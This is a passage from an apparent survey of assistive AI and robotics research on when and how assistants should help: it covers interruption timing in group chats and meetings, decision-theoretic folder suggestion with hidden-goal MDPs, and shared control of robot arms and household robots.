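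Even the effect on speed is uncertain. In an experiment in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), people who were interrupted finished their tasks faster than those who were not, and their work was just as good. But they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort, which suggests that they had hurried to make up for the interruptions. A 2010 working paper, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, reports the opposite effect on speed in its title, along with the finding that interruptions "don't affect stress, pressure or flow".

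Mark and colleagues also found that the context of an interruption made no difference. But the office workers in Mark's earlier study called an interruption a distraction if it concerned another project, and welcomed it as "interaction" if it concerned their current work. BusyBody could not make this distinction because it usually estimated how disruptive a standard alert would be, whatever the message said.

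### The right moment in a group chat

In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built PITCH to study the timing of particular messages. They recruited 89 people, many of them from universities, to chat by text in groups of two to four. The groups spent 15 to 25 minutes discussing a research question or planning a trip or event, with no script and no AI in the conversation.

Afterwards, the participants reread their chat and wrote messages containing facts that could have helped, such as how long the train from Boston to New York takes. They could use search and AI drafting tools. Each member of the group then marked the best turn (a single contribution to the chat) after which to insert each message, and the earliest and latest acceptable turns. They could also decide that the message should not appear at all. The 35 chats produced 384 messages and 1,091 of these judgments.

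People agreed on a rough period more often than on an exact moment. For 77% of the messages, there was at least one turn that everyone who placed the message found acceptable, but they all chose the same best turn for only 30%. The earliest and latest choices of best turn were typically two turns apart, though for about a tenth of the messages the gap was 19 turns or more. Some messages had more than one good place, such as a suggestion about snacks that could fit when the group first mentioned food or when it returned to the subject much later. Participants who reconsidered a judgment after seeing the others' choices kept their original best turn 85% of the time, so most of these differences were not careless mistakes.

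Wang and colleagues then gave the messages to 15 AI models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and had them choose the timing. In the most realistic test, a model saw the chat one turn at a time, decided at each turn whether to insert the message, and could not undo an insertion. In easier versions, it could look five turns ahead or read the whole chat first. People who had not taken part in the chats also did the turn-by-turn test.

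| Who chose the turn | Matched at least one participant's best turn | Acceptable to at least one participant |
|---|---|---|
| Models, turn by turn | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, seeing the whole chat | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Outsiders, turn by turn | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The models could recognise a good place for a message once they had seen how the chat turned out, but they had trouble anticipating it when they read the chat one turn at a time. In that setting, they inserted 46.4% of messages before anyone considered them acceptable and 1% too late. On average, they inserted messages about a quarter of the way through a chat, while participants placed them about halfway through.

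The test makes early mistakes likely. If the right moment comes after 20 turns, a model must correctly wait 20 times in a row. If it had a 3% chance of speaking by mistake at each turn, and the mistakes were independent, it would speak too early 46% of the time. A live assistant faces the same difficulty, since it cannot take back an interruption. The outsiders were also early in 39.7% of cases.

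The models' written reasoning suggests a further cause, which is that they rarely checked whether a better moment to speak was coming. Wang and colleagues used another AI model to sort the reasons that 13 of the models gave for speaking. In 92.8% of cases, the reason was that the message fitted the current point in the conversation. Only 0.14% explicitly addressed whether to wait for a later point.

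Wang and colleagues conclude that models do worse than laypeople at this task, which is true of the average model but not of the best one. Gemini 3.6 Flash matched someone's best turn 32.8% of the time, compared with 23.7% for laypeople. The comparison is a little shaky, though, because the paper gives the number of laypeople's placements as 192 in one place and 331 in another.

PITCH has limits as a measure of welcome interruption. The participants judged the timing in hindsight, and nobody saw how a chat would have gone if the message had arrived during it. They also wrote the messages to be helpful, and only 4% of their judgments were that a message should not appear. PITCH therefore tests when to speak much more thoroughly than whether to speak. It also treats each message separately, so it cannot show how people's patience changes after the third or fourth message.

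### Giving partial credit for timing

PITCH's main scores penalize a message that arrives one turn too early as much as one that arrives 20 turns too early. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a score that falls gradually as the timing gets worse. The study used recordings of people doing practical tasks, such as making coffee, while a human instructor watched through a camera worn by the person doing the task and gave spoken guidance.

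For each unprompted remark, they marked the first sign that help might be needed (t_early), the moment when there was enough evidence to be sure (t_evid), and the last moment at which the remark would still be useful (t_latest). A remark at time t gets full marks at t_evid. Before that, and back as far as t_early, the score is:

1 − 0.7 × ((t_evid − t) / (t_evid − t_early))²

From t_evid until t_latest, it is:

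√cos(90° × (t − t_evid) / (t_latest − t_evid))

Outside this period the score is zero. Suppose a man making coffee reaches for the wrong filter at 0 seconds, clearly means to use it by 4 seconds, and has poured the water by 14 seconds. A warning scores 0.3 at 0 seconds, 0.83 at 2 seconds and 1 at 4 seconds. The score then falls slowly at first, to 0.84 at 9 seconds, and faster after that, to 0.40 at 13 seconds.

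Zhao and colleagues chose this shape to fit the ratings that three researchers gave to six possible timings for each of 79 remarks. A simpler score that fell in a straight line on either side of the best moment had an average correlation of 0.83 with these ratings, compared with 0.65 for a score based only on whether the remark came within the period. The curved score matched the ratings more closely than the straight one. But the raters were researchers watching recordings, whereas PITCH would have used the judgment of the people who had been making the coffee.

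*FLUID* also separates necessary remarks from optional ones. A remark is necessary if the person would otherwise make a mistake, get stuck or lack information, and an assistant loses nothing by leaving out the rest. In one set of recordings, where people had read the instructions beforehand and worked at their own pace, a necessary remark followed 12.9% of completed steps. In another set, where people depended on the instructor for each step, the figure was 65.9%. A rule such as "give the next instruction whenever a step is complete" would therefore suit the second group much better than the first.

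### Speaking up or raising a hand

An assistant that is unsure when to speak can let the people it would interrupt decide. In *Jarvis* (2026), Oh, Hiraki and colleagues built a speech agent that joins video meetings about a document it has read. It offers a remark if the group gets a fact wrong or cannot find a fact it needs. In "speak" mode, it waits for about two seconds of silence, then talks, and it stops if someone talks over it for half a second. In "hand-raise" mode, it puts up a virtual hand and speaks only if someone says something like "go ahead". If nobody does so within a minute, it drops the remark.

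In both modes, *Jarvis* first gives people time to correct themselves. It normally intervenes only after detecting the same problem twice, and a separate check looks for a correction in the recent conversation. Oh and colleagues tested this on artificial conversations in which a speaker made an error and then corrected it. *Jarvis* stayed silent after 97% of the corrections. When they removed the waiting rule and the check, it stayed silent in only 16% of these cases, and usually spoke before the person could correct the error.

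They also tried both modes with 23 people in live meetings about research papers. On a five-point scale where higher meant less intrusive, speak mode scored 3.57 and hand-raise mode 4.70. Ten people preferred hand-raise mode, five preferred speak mode, and eight said it depended. Every group used speak mode first, so some of the difference may come from getting used to the agent.

Raising a hand disrupts people less than asking a question, as LookOut did before scheduling a meeting, because they can notice the hand without stopping. But it can delay the agent's remark. The group usually gave permission within 6.5 seconds, but a tenth of the waits lasted more than 50 seconds, and nine remarks expired because nobody called on the agent. After a long wait, a correction may be of little use because the discussion has already built on the mistake.

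### Is evaluation the bottleneck?

Tao An's 2026 survey *When Should the Agent Speak?* argues that research on interruption and research on AI agents have developed with almost no citations between them. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers developed rigorous models of how much interruptions disrupt people, but had no assistant capable of doing much. Since 2024 they have had capable agents, but these agents account for disruption only partially, for example through a penalty for false alarms or a measure of mental load.

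BusyBody fits the first half of this account well because it could estimate how disruptive an alert would be, but somebody else had to write the message. LookOut fits less well because it could fill in a calendar appointment, though it could do little else. PITCH supports the second half, since models that had a useful message almost never considered waiting. *PRISM* is one exception. It decides whether to intervene based on how harmful false alarms and missed chances would be, and on a standard test of proactive agents it reduced false alarms by about 23% compared with strong alternatives. An would presumably count PRISM as one of the fragments, since assessing the harm of a false alarm is only part of estimating how much an interruption would disrupt a particular person at a particular moment.

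More broadly, An argues that evaluation holds the field back. Developers can train an agent by trial and error only if they have a reward that reflects what they want, and nobody has a validated one for well-timed help. A general assistant has no equivalent of the step count available to exercise apps. Such an app can decide at random whether to send a reminder at a given moment, then check whether the person walked more in the next half hour.

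The experiments on interruption strengthen this argument. Mark and colleagues found that the people they interrupted worked faster but felt worse, so an assistant rewarded for how quickly people finish their work might learn to interrupt more. Asking users whether each interruption was welcome would avoid that mistake, but each question would be another interruption, as with BusyBody.

Judgments by AI models are cheaper, and *ProACT* relies on them heavily. Its test contains 3,244 moments from group discussions. Half of these moments call for an intervention, such as reminding the group of a forgotten budget. AI models labelled the real conversations first, and people reviewed 694 examples where the labels conflicted or the evidence was unclear. Another AI model then scored the agents' responses. *ProACT* did better than ordinary chat, but ordinary chat just produced the next reply, so part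 of the gain may come from being able to stay silent. Wang and colleagues raise a more basic objection to such methods, which is that a transcript records what people said but not when they would have welcomed information that nobody gave them.

Still, a lack of good measures does not explain every failure. A simple rule about waiting made *Jarvis* far less disruptive, without a reward for good timing. PITCH's participants provided the kind of human judgments that the field lacks, and they often disagreed about the best moment. More such data would help developers predict each person's preferences, but someone would still have to decide whose preference counts when an assistant speaks to a whole group.

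An proposes a new benchmark that includes an explicit penalty for interruption, and has run its measures on 131.5 hours of labelled material. The trial showed that the measures can distinguish between different strategies for interrupting. It would take a trial with users to find out whether people would want to live with the strategy that scores best.

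## A desktop assistant that guesses which folder the user wants

When someone opens or saves a file, an assistant that guesses the right folder saves her some clicks, and a wrong guess may add some. Benefit and harm can both be counted in clicks, which makes this task easier to study than a group chat, where people disagree about when a message would be welcome. Researchers at Oregon State University used the folder task to test a general theory of assistance. Fern and colleagues presented the theory in 2007 with two computer games, and their 2014 paper adds the folder task and proofs about how well such an assistant can do.

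### Three suggestions, priced in clicks

Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich, in *Fewer Clicks and Less Frustration* (2006), had already built a program for this task, called FolderPredictor. When a Windows user opened or saved a file, the dialog box started in the program's first-choice folder and showed shortcuts to two others. One click took her up a level, down into a subfolder or to a shortcut. If d is the number of clicks between two folders, the cost of reaching folder f from suggestions a₁, a₂ and a₃ is:

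cost = min{d(a₁, f), d(a₂, f) + 1, d(a₃, f) + 1}

The extra 1 is the click on the shortcut. FolderPredictor chose the three folders that would require the fewest clicks on average, given how likely the user was to want each folder.

It estimated those probabilities from past use. The user told the program which task she was working on, such as teaching a particular course. Each time she used a folder for that task, the program cut the weight of all the task's folders by 15% and then added 1 to the weight of the folder she had used. A folder she stopped using would lose about four-fifths of its weight after she used the task's other folders ten times.

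Sometimes the best suggestion is a less probable folder that is closer to the others the user might want. Suppose the woman with the Lisbon photos has a folder called "Photos", which contains "Travel" and "Home". Each of those contains two folders, which each contain two more, making eight at the bottom. She is equally likely to want any of the eight. If the assistant opens one of them, it is right one time in eight, and otherwise she has to climb back up. Averaged over all eight, she needs 4.25 clicks. If it opens "Photos", it is never right, but she always needs only three.

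Two professors and two graduate students used FolderPredictor for four months to a year. It cut the average number of clicks to the right folder by 49.9%, compared with starting from the folder Windows would have opened. Windows usually opened the last folder used. This was exactly right about half the time, more often than FolderPredictor, but was more than three clicks away in about 40% of cases. Bao and Dietterich later tried combining the two approaches in *FolderPredictor* (2010), using four weeks of data from six office workers. The best version started in the folder last used in the same program and kept FolderPredictor's choices for the two shortcuts, which reduced the average by a further 10%.

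FolderPredictor made its suggestions once per file. If the woman ignored them and clicked on "Travel", the suggestions didn't change, although her click was good evidence of which folder she wanted.

### The hidden-goal MDP

Fern and colleagues use that evidence by modeling assistance as a hidden-goal Markov decision process (hidden-goal MDP), a POMDP in which the assistant can see everything except the user's goal.

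| Part of the model | In the folder task |
|---|---|
| States | The folder now open and the three suggestions on offer |
| Goals | Every folder the user might want |
| User's actions | Opening another folder or taking a suggestion |
| Assistant's actions | Choosing three folders to suggest |
| Transition probabilities | What each action does to the state |
| Reward | −1 for each click |
| User's policy | The probability of each click, given the state and her goal |
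| Starting probabilities | Which folder is open at first, and how likely each goal is |

The user and the assistant take turns until she reaches her folder or the task runs out of steps. The assistant tries to maximise the expected total reward, which here means using the fewest clicks. Unlike a person in an assistance game, this user does not adapt her behaviour to what the assistant believes.

After each of her actions, the assistant updates its belief with Bayes' rule. This requires a user model, π(a | s, g), which gives the probability that a user with goal g would take action a in state s.

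### A user model from an assumption of near-rationality

Lumiere's experts wrote their user model by hand, and LookOut needed about 1,000 labelled messages. Fern and colleagues derive theirs from the task itself. They assume that people are nearly rational, so that someone who wants a particular folder will usually, but not always, click towards it. If c(a, s, g) is the total number of clicks she would need if she took action a and then the shortest route, the model is:

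π(a | s, g) = exp(−K × c(a, s, g)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities of all the user's possible actions add up to one. The constant K represents how reliable the user is. When K is zero, she clicks at random, and as K rises, she makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose the woman is in "Photos" and wants a folder somewhere in "Travel". She can reach it in three clicks if she opens "Travel" first, but would need five if she opened "Home" first, because she would have to come back. With K set to 1, the model gives her a 0.88 probability of opening "Travel" and a 0.12 probability of opening "Home". When she opens "Travel", the probability the assistant assigns to her wanting one of the four folders inside it therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and the assistant can adjust its suggestions accordingly.

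The assistant can use this model before it has seen the user do anything, and the model improves with experience. The assistant treats the starting model as a number of imaginary past actions and adds real ones as they happen. For example, suppose two routes to a goal are equally short, and the starting model counts as ten imaginary trips, five by each route. If the user then makes ten real trips, all by the same route, the estimated probability of that route rises from 0.5 to 15 out of 20, or 0.75.

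### Choosing the next suggestion

To choose an action, the assistant works out how good each one would be for every possible goal, then averages the results using its belief:

expected cost of a = sum over all goals g of P(g) × Q_g(s, a)

Q_g(s, a) is the cost from now on if the assistant takes action a and then helps as well as possible, knowing that the goal is g. The calculation therefore assumes that all doubt about the goal will disappear after one step. Under this assumption, asking the user a question has no value, because the assistant would learn the goal anyway. Fern and colleagues argue that the assumption is often harmless, since people reveal their goals as they work on the task. They left questions out of their experiments.

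Even this calculation can be too slow, because with 226 folders there are more than a billion combinations of open folder and suggestions. The folder assistant therefore uses simulations called rollouts. For each set of suggestions it considers, it simulates the user finishing the job without further help and counts her clicks.

### Doors, recipes and folders

Twelve computer science graduate students played the two games. In the doorman game, they crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch something, such as wood or gold. They had to open a door to leave each square, and it closed again after one step. After each of the player's actions, the assistant could open one door.

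In the kitchen game, players cooked one of eight dishes with ingredients from two shelves. The assistant could open the shelves, fetch ingredients, mix and heat, and it could take several of these actions in a row. It could not pour anything into the bowl, because nobody could undo pouring.

| Game and method | Fewest actions without help | Player's actions with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
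| Doorman, with rollouts | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doorman, without rollouts | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Kitchen, with rollouts | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Kitchen, without rollouts | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

The savings are measured against a perfect player rather than people playing alone. Real players take detours, so the assistant may have saved them more than these figures. In the doorman game, an assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78%. Even that assistant could not have saved everything, because the player always opened the first door.

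In the kitchen, the version with rollouts acted more readily, while the other tended to wait until one dish was much more likely than the rest. In an earlier account from 2006, Fern and colleagues report savings of only about 40% with seven recipes. Most of those recipes shared ingredients, and the player had to put back anything the assistant fetched by mistake, so the assistant often did nothing.

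Planning further ahead helped little, given how much more computing it took. In simulated doorman games, it raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the kitchen, it made almost no difference.

Fern and colleagues replayed 810 real requests to open or save a file with a simulated user, who accepted any suggestion that shortened the route to the right folder and otherwise took the shortest route. Unlike FolderPredictor, the new assistant updated its suggestions after every click and considered all 226 folders, including those the user had never opened. The table gives the average number of clicks needed to reach the right folder.

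| Folders considered | Suggestions made once | Suggestions updated after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Those used before, and the folders above them | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

Together, the two changes saved about 10%. Fern and colleagues give the average for the Windows default as 2.6 clicks, so about nine-tenths of the improvement over Windows came from the original FolderPredictor. The simulated user also behaved much as the assistant's user model predicted, so the test gives little evidence of how the assistant would cope with someone who had forgotten where she put a file.

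### Why perfect help is hard to compute

All these assistants rely on approximations, and Fern and colleagues prove that exact solutions are hard to compute in general. For hidden-goal MDPs, deciding whether any policy can earn a given expected reward in a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and nobody knows an efficient method that works for all such problems.

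The result holds for hidden-goal MDPs even if every action has a predictable effect, because the user may still act at random. For POMDPs in general, predictable effects make the problem easier, though still hard.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a case of assistance. The user and the assistant take turns setting the variables in a formula to true or false, and the user picks her values at random. Her secret goal is to make one particular clause true. Her actions don't reveal which clause until the end, so the assistant can be sure of success only with a plan that works for every clause, and finding such a plan means solving the puzzle. Fern and colleagues call these cases "quite pathological", since people's actions usually reveal something about what they want.

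### Help that the user can ignore

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, looked for a more realistic model in which a simple method would do well. In their helper action MDP, each action the user might take has a matching helper action that makes it easier. If the help suits her goal, she accepts it and gains a reward of 1. Otherwise, she continues as before. The model assumes that she is competent, always recognises useful help and loses nothing when the help is wrong.

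Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete, but a simple "myopic" rule, which looks only at the next step, performs nearly as well. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the user has done so far. It then offers the action that would suit the largest share of them, weighted by how likely each goal was at the start.

An assistant that knew the goal would have every offer accepted. The simple rule's regret, which is how far it falls short of that, is therefore the number of offers the user rejects. Fern and Tadepalli prove that its expected regret is never greater than the entropy of the starting probabilities:

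H = −(sum over all goals g of P(g) × log₂ P(g))

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Each of the woman's eight folders has a probability of 1/8, and log₂(1/8) is −3, so the entropy is 3 bits. If the assistant highlights one subfolder at each level, which she can open with a single key, it will make at most three wrong suggestions on average.

The proof shows that every rejected offer rules out at least half of the remaining probability. If the offer suited goals holding half or more of that probability, the rejection removes them all. If it suited less than half, so did the action she took instead, because the assistant had picked the action that suited the largest share. Only the goals that suit her action remain, so less than half is left. After one rejection at most four of the eight folders are left, after two at most two, and after three only the folder she wants. For a goal with starting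 probability P(g), the number of rejections cannot exceed −log₂ P(g), and averaging this limit over all the goals gives the entropy.

In this tree, the assistant has an even chance of being wrong at each of the three levels, so it makes 1.5 wrong suggestions on average. No assistant could do better, because the two subfolders at each level are equally likely to be the right one.

The assistant does better when it knows her habits. Suppose she wants one particular folder in "Travel" 65% of the time and each of the other seven 5% of the time. The entropy drops to about 1.9 bits, and the simple rule makes only 0.6 wrong suggestions on average. If the assistant does not know about her favourite and treats all eight folders as equally likely, the bound returns to 3. It rises to about 3.9 if the assistant expects a favourite when she actually uses all eight equally.

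Fern and Tadepalli find this bound on wrong suggestions satisfying because it roughly equals the amount of information the user would need to give to tell the assistant her goal. The bound also grows slowly with the number of folders. With 226 folders and no knowledge of her habits, the assistant would make at most seven wrong suggestions.

### When a wrong suggestion costs attention

The guarantee fails if the user makes a mistake. If the woman opens "Home" by accident, the simple rule removes every folder in "Travel" from its list, including the one she wants. The same happens if she changes her mind. In early informal trials of the games, people changed their goals partway through, so Fern and colleagues assigned goals in the experiments. The assistant with the near-rational user model can recover from a mistake because it gives wrong clicks some probability, but the theorem does not cover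 that assistant.

The assumption that wrong help does no harm is also doubtful. Fern and Tadepalli say that a user loses nothing by rejecting a folder suggestion, and they include Microsoft's paperclip among the systems that fit their model, since the user has the final say. Yet people found the paperclip annoying even though they could dismiss it. A wrong first choice from FolderPredictor could also add clicks, because the dialog box opened in that folder. In the woman's tree, starting in the wrong bottom folder can leave her six clicks from the right one, instead of three from "Photos".

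Suppose the attention she loses to a rejected suggestion is c, in units where she gains 1 from a useful one. The assistant should then make a suggestion only if its probability of being right is above c / (1 + c), which is the action threshold from LookOut with a benefit of 1. If c is zero, the threshold is zero, and the assistant might as well always suggest something. In the doorman game, where opening a wrong door had no penalty, the assistant never chose to do nothing.

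If c is 2, the threshold is 0.67. With eight equally likely folders, every suggestion has a 0.5 probability of being right, so the assistant should stay silent throughout. If it used the simple rule anyway, it would still make 1.5 wrong suggestions on average. She would lose 3 from these and gain only 1.5 from the 1.5 right ones, so she would be better off without the assistant. Limiting the number of mistakes therefore isn't enough to show that help is worth having when each mistake harms the user.

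If the user has a favourite folder, the same penalty makes the assistant more selective. It can suggest "Travel" with a 0.8 probability of being right, and if she goes that way, its next two suggestions towards the favourite have probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.93. Once she leaves that route, the remaining folders are equally likely, so the assistant should make no more suggestions. It would make at most one wrong suggestion per file.

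The time users spend reading suggestions could also cancel out some of the savings in the folder test. When the assistant considered all 226 folders, updating the suggestions after every click saved 0.085 clicks per file. If a click takes a second, that is less than a tenth of a second, and a user could easily spend longer than that reading the new suggestions. The saving of about 1.4 clicks compared with Windows is much larger, so reading time is less likely to cancel it out.

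Counting clicks also leaves out other effort. Users had to tell FolderPredictor whenever they changed tasks, which they called the system's biggest burden. They often forgot until a dialog box opened in a folder for the wrong task. Bao and Dietterich suspected that landing in the wrong folder was frustrating even when the right one was close by, but they did not measure this. Still, several users said they were "addicted" to the program and missed it on other computers.

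A patent titled *Decision-theoretic methods for identifying relevant substructures of a hierarchical file structure* includes a "list scan penalty" in its estimate of the effort needed to reach a folder. But a fixed penalty wouldn't account for changes in how busy the user is, which BusyBody was designed to estimate. Fern and colleagues suggest combining their model with the one in COACH, a system that prompted people with dementia while they washed their hands. In COACH, the goal was known, but how responsive the person was to prompts was not. A combined assistant would have to infer both the user's goal and their responsiveness.

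## Robots that share control or chores with a person

The folder assistant could only make suggestions, and the user always chose where to click. When a robot arm helps someone who is already steering it, the help changes every movement, so she has to steer against unwanted help instead of just ignoring it. Roboticists call this shared control or shared autonomy. An early example, from 1963, was a manipulator for radioactive material that could turn a crank even when the operator's movements were imprecise.

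### Mixing two commands

Suppose a woman uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a table with a mug and a bottle on it. The robot can predict which object she wants and how she would like the hand to move. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, show that many ways of helping her amount to mixing two commands, which they call policy blending:

robot's movement = (1 − α) × U + α × P

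U is the user's command, P is the movement the robot predicts she wants, and α is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. The share depends on how confident the robot is in its prediction. One simple measure assumes that the robot is more likely to be right as the hand gets closer to the predicted object:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d / D)

Here d is the distance to the object, and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. Suppose D is 40 cm and α equals the confidence. The woman pushes the joystick to move the hand straight ahead at 10 cm a second. The robot predicts that she wants the mug, and would move the hand 8 cm forward and 6 cm to the right each second. When the hand is 30 cm from the mug, α is 0.25, and the hand moves 9.5 cm forward and 1.5 cm to the right each second. At 10 cm, α is 0.75, and the hand moves 8.5 cm forward and 4.5 cm to the right each second.

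If she really wants the bottle, this help gets in her way. With α at 0.75, she would have to push left at 18 cm a second just to keep the hand from drifting right.

Dragan and Srinivasa compared two ways for a robot to share control with a person. In the timid version, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence in its prediction of the person's goal, but it never took full control. In the aggressive version, the robot took over once its confidence passed a threshold. Eight students used their own arm movements to steer a robot towards one of two objects. By design, the robot predicted the wrong object in half the tasks until the student's movements made the choice clear.

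Tasks took an average of 19.4 seconds longer with the aggressive version, but the robot was wrong half the time, and few designers would use a robot like that. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that the aggressive version would be faster overall if the robot was wrong in less than 16% of cases. By the formula for LookOut's action threshold, this means a wrong takeover loses about five times as much time as a right one saves.

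The students mostly preferred whichever version was faster for them. But on easy tasks where the robot was right, some preferred the timid version because they felt more in control, even though they were slightly slower with it. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without realising that they had lost control, and thought the robot matched their intentions very well. People can therefore still feel in control after losing it, as long as the robot does what they would have done.

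Aggressive help also made the goal harder to predict, because people steered less precisely when the robot did most of the work. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending usually assumes the most likely goal and gives little help until the robot is confident. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, instead treat the goal as the hidden part of a POMDP. Their robot helps with all the likely goals at once by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost across them, as Fern and colleagues' folder assistant does.

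Suppose the mug and the bottle are 20 cm apart, and the robot's hand is 40 cm back from the point midway between them. The robot estimates that the user is equally likely to want either. If the hand moves 10 cm towards the mug, it gets 10 cm closer to the mug and about 8.5 cm closer to the bottle, an average of 9.2 cm. If it moves 10 cm straight ahead, it gets 9.6 cm closer to both, so the robot should go straight ahead even though it can't tell which object the user wants. Once the hand is directly between them, moving towards one object takes it away from the other, and the robot has to rely on the user's command.

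Like the folder assistant, this method, called hindsight optimization, assumes that all doubt about the user's goal will disappear after one step, so the robot never asks a question or moves just to see how the user reacts. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage because people who are already steering would probably find questions frustrating.

The robot updates its belief about the user's goal using only the joystick commands. If it also used the hand's position, it would treat its own movements towards the mug as evidence that the user wanted the mug. The hidden experts in Microsoft's Excel study made a similar mistake.

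Ten people with robotics experience used hindsight optimization and a version of blending to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with hindsight optimization and used the joysticks less. Javdani and colleagues expected them to prefer it too, but the participants tended to rate blending higher.

| Question, on a seven-point scale | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Would like to use blending | 4.9 |
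| Would like to use hindsight optimization | 4.1 |
| Which do you prefer? (1 = blending, 7 = hindsight optimization) | 2.9 |

The participants knew they were faster with hindsight optimization, but they felt more in control with blending. One said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own". Those who liked hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the work and corrected it with small pushes, while those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot.

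The evidence for the gain in speed is stronger than the evidence about preferences, where the difference was not statistically significant. Each person made only three recorded grasps with each method, and some thought they might come to like hindsight optimization with practice. Still, the robot's calculation already penalized departures from the user's command. The penalty was the same for everyone, although these ten people seem to have wanted different amounts of help.

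### The nearest action that is good enough

Instead of mixing commands, a robot can carry out the user's own command unless it is a bad one. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each available action a value, measured from the worst action, which counts as zero. The robot rules out any action that fails this test:

value of the action ≥ (1 − tolerance) × value of the best action

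It picks the remaining action closest to what the user asked for. A tolerance of 0 allows only the best action, and a tolerance of 1 allows any action.

Reddy and colleagues tested this in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft using two side thrusters and a main engine. Suppose the player fires the left thruster while the craft is falling too fast, and the actions have these values:

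| Action | Value | Parts that match the player's command |
|---|---|---|
| Left thruster only (the player's command) | 3 | 2 |
| Left thruster and main engine | 6 | 1 |
| Main engine only | 10 | 0 |
| Right thruster and main engine | 7 | 0 |
| Nothing | 2 | 1 |
| Right thruster only | 0 | 1 |

With a tolerance of 0.6, an action needs a value of at least 4. The closest qualifying action fires the left thruster and the main engine, so the player still goes left but falls more slowly. At 0.8, the player's own command qualifies. At 0.2, the software overrides the player's command and fires only the main engine.

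Staying close to the player's command matters because people steer by watching what their actions do. If the software keeps overriding them, they lose that feedback and their commands get worse. The software also needs good commands because the landing site changes each time and only the player can see it. The software has no list of possible goals and no model of the user. It learns by trial and error which actions lead to safe landings, and treats the player's command as one more sensor reading.

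Without a player, the software landed in only 2.6% of attempts. A simulated pilot with slow reactions, flying alone, landed 15% of the time and crashed 75% of the time. Together they landed 28.7% of the time and crashed 18.6% of the time. Twelve people then played 30 games with the software and 30 without it. All twelve landed more often and crashed less often with its help, although players found it somewhat inconsistent and thought it slowed the descent too much.

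Reddy and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.6 to suit an average player. In simulations, the best tolerance depended on why the pilot needed help. It was about 0.5 for pilots who reacted slowly or sometimes pressed the wrong key, but 0 for one who only signalled which way to go and left the rest to the software.

They also had four people land a real drone on a pad with its camera pointing at a particular object, such as a red chair. The software had the pad's location but not the identity of the object. The tolerance was 1 while the person was pressing a key and 0 otherwise, so the drone followed every command exactly and flew itself the rest of the time. People turned the camera first, then let the software fly the drone to the pad, which they could rarely reach alone. Dividing the work this way clearly succeeded, but the experiment did not test the rule of choosing the nearest good action,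 because the software never adjusted a command.

### Chores that fit several goals

A household robot has its own hands, so it can help without taking over the person's movements. It can still get in the way by fetching the wrong things or leaving them in the wrong place. In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) describe someone who takes two forks from a cabinet. The robot infers that they are setting two places but can't tell whether they will use the dining table or the coffee table. So it hands them two plates, which they will need at either table.

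NOPA keeps up to 20 guesses at a time, each consisting of a goal and a plan for the person's next few steps. A neural network proposes the goals. When the person does something that isn't in a plan, NOPA drops that guess, and when no guesses are left it makes new ones. It then scores each step it could help with:

score = (probability that the step is needed × steps saved) − robot's own steps − penalty for rearranging the home

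Suppose 18 of the 20 guesses include the person holding a plate. The person would need 30 steps to get one, and the robot can bring it in 8. Without the penalty, the score for bringing it is 0.9 × 22 − 8, or 11.8. Only 10 of the guesses include a plate on the dining table. Putting one there would take the person 40 steps and the robot 15, so the score is 0.5 × 25 − 15, or −2.5.

The penalty also leads the robot to correct its wrong guesses. If it has picked up a third fork and the person needs only two, it puts the fork back. Without this part of the score, NOPA made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home, but its speed changed little.

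In a simulated home, NOPA saved more time than any other method that had to infer the goal. One of the other methods, inspired by empowerment (a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next), chose steps common to many randomly drawn goals. It gave little help, so even a robot that looks for shared steps needs some idea of which goals are likely. NOPA also saved the most time when ten people controlled the character it was helping. But Puig and colleagues report only how much faster people finished, and Javdani's study shows that speed can be a poor guide to whether people liked the help.

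### Leaving people what they can do

A robot can help too much even when the goal is clear. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Smart Help* that taking over tasks from disabled or older people can damage their self-esteem and deprive them of practice. Their robot therefore estimates both what a person wants and what they can do, such as how high they can reach, how much they can lift and whether they can open things. In one example, a person carries a potato to the microwave but cannot open the door, so the robot opens it and leaves the rest to the person.

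In training, the robot gained 20 points for completing one of the person's goals but lost 30 if the person could have done it alone, so unnecessary help lost it 10 points overall. If these were the only rewards, the robot should help when the probability that the person needs it is above one-third. The robot also lost 20 points if the task was unfinished at the end. When finishing the task depends on one step, this penalty lowers the threshold to one-fifth.

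A robot that faced the 30-point penalty from the start completed only 18% of tasks with the person, probably because it learned to hold back before it had learned to help. When Cao and colleagues added the penalty later, the success rate was 48%. A robot trained for just as long without the penalty did equally well, but more of its help was unnecessary. It scored 0.455 for how necessary its help was, compared with 0.498 for the robot trained with the later penalty. This difference is small, and the measure is unclear. By the formula they give, the score could never be higher than the success rate, yet 0.498 is above 48%.

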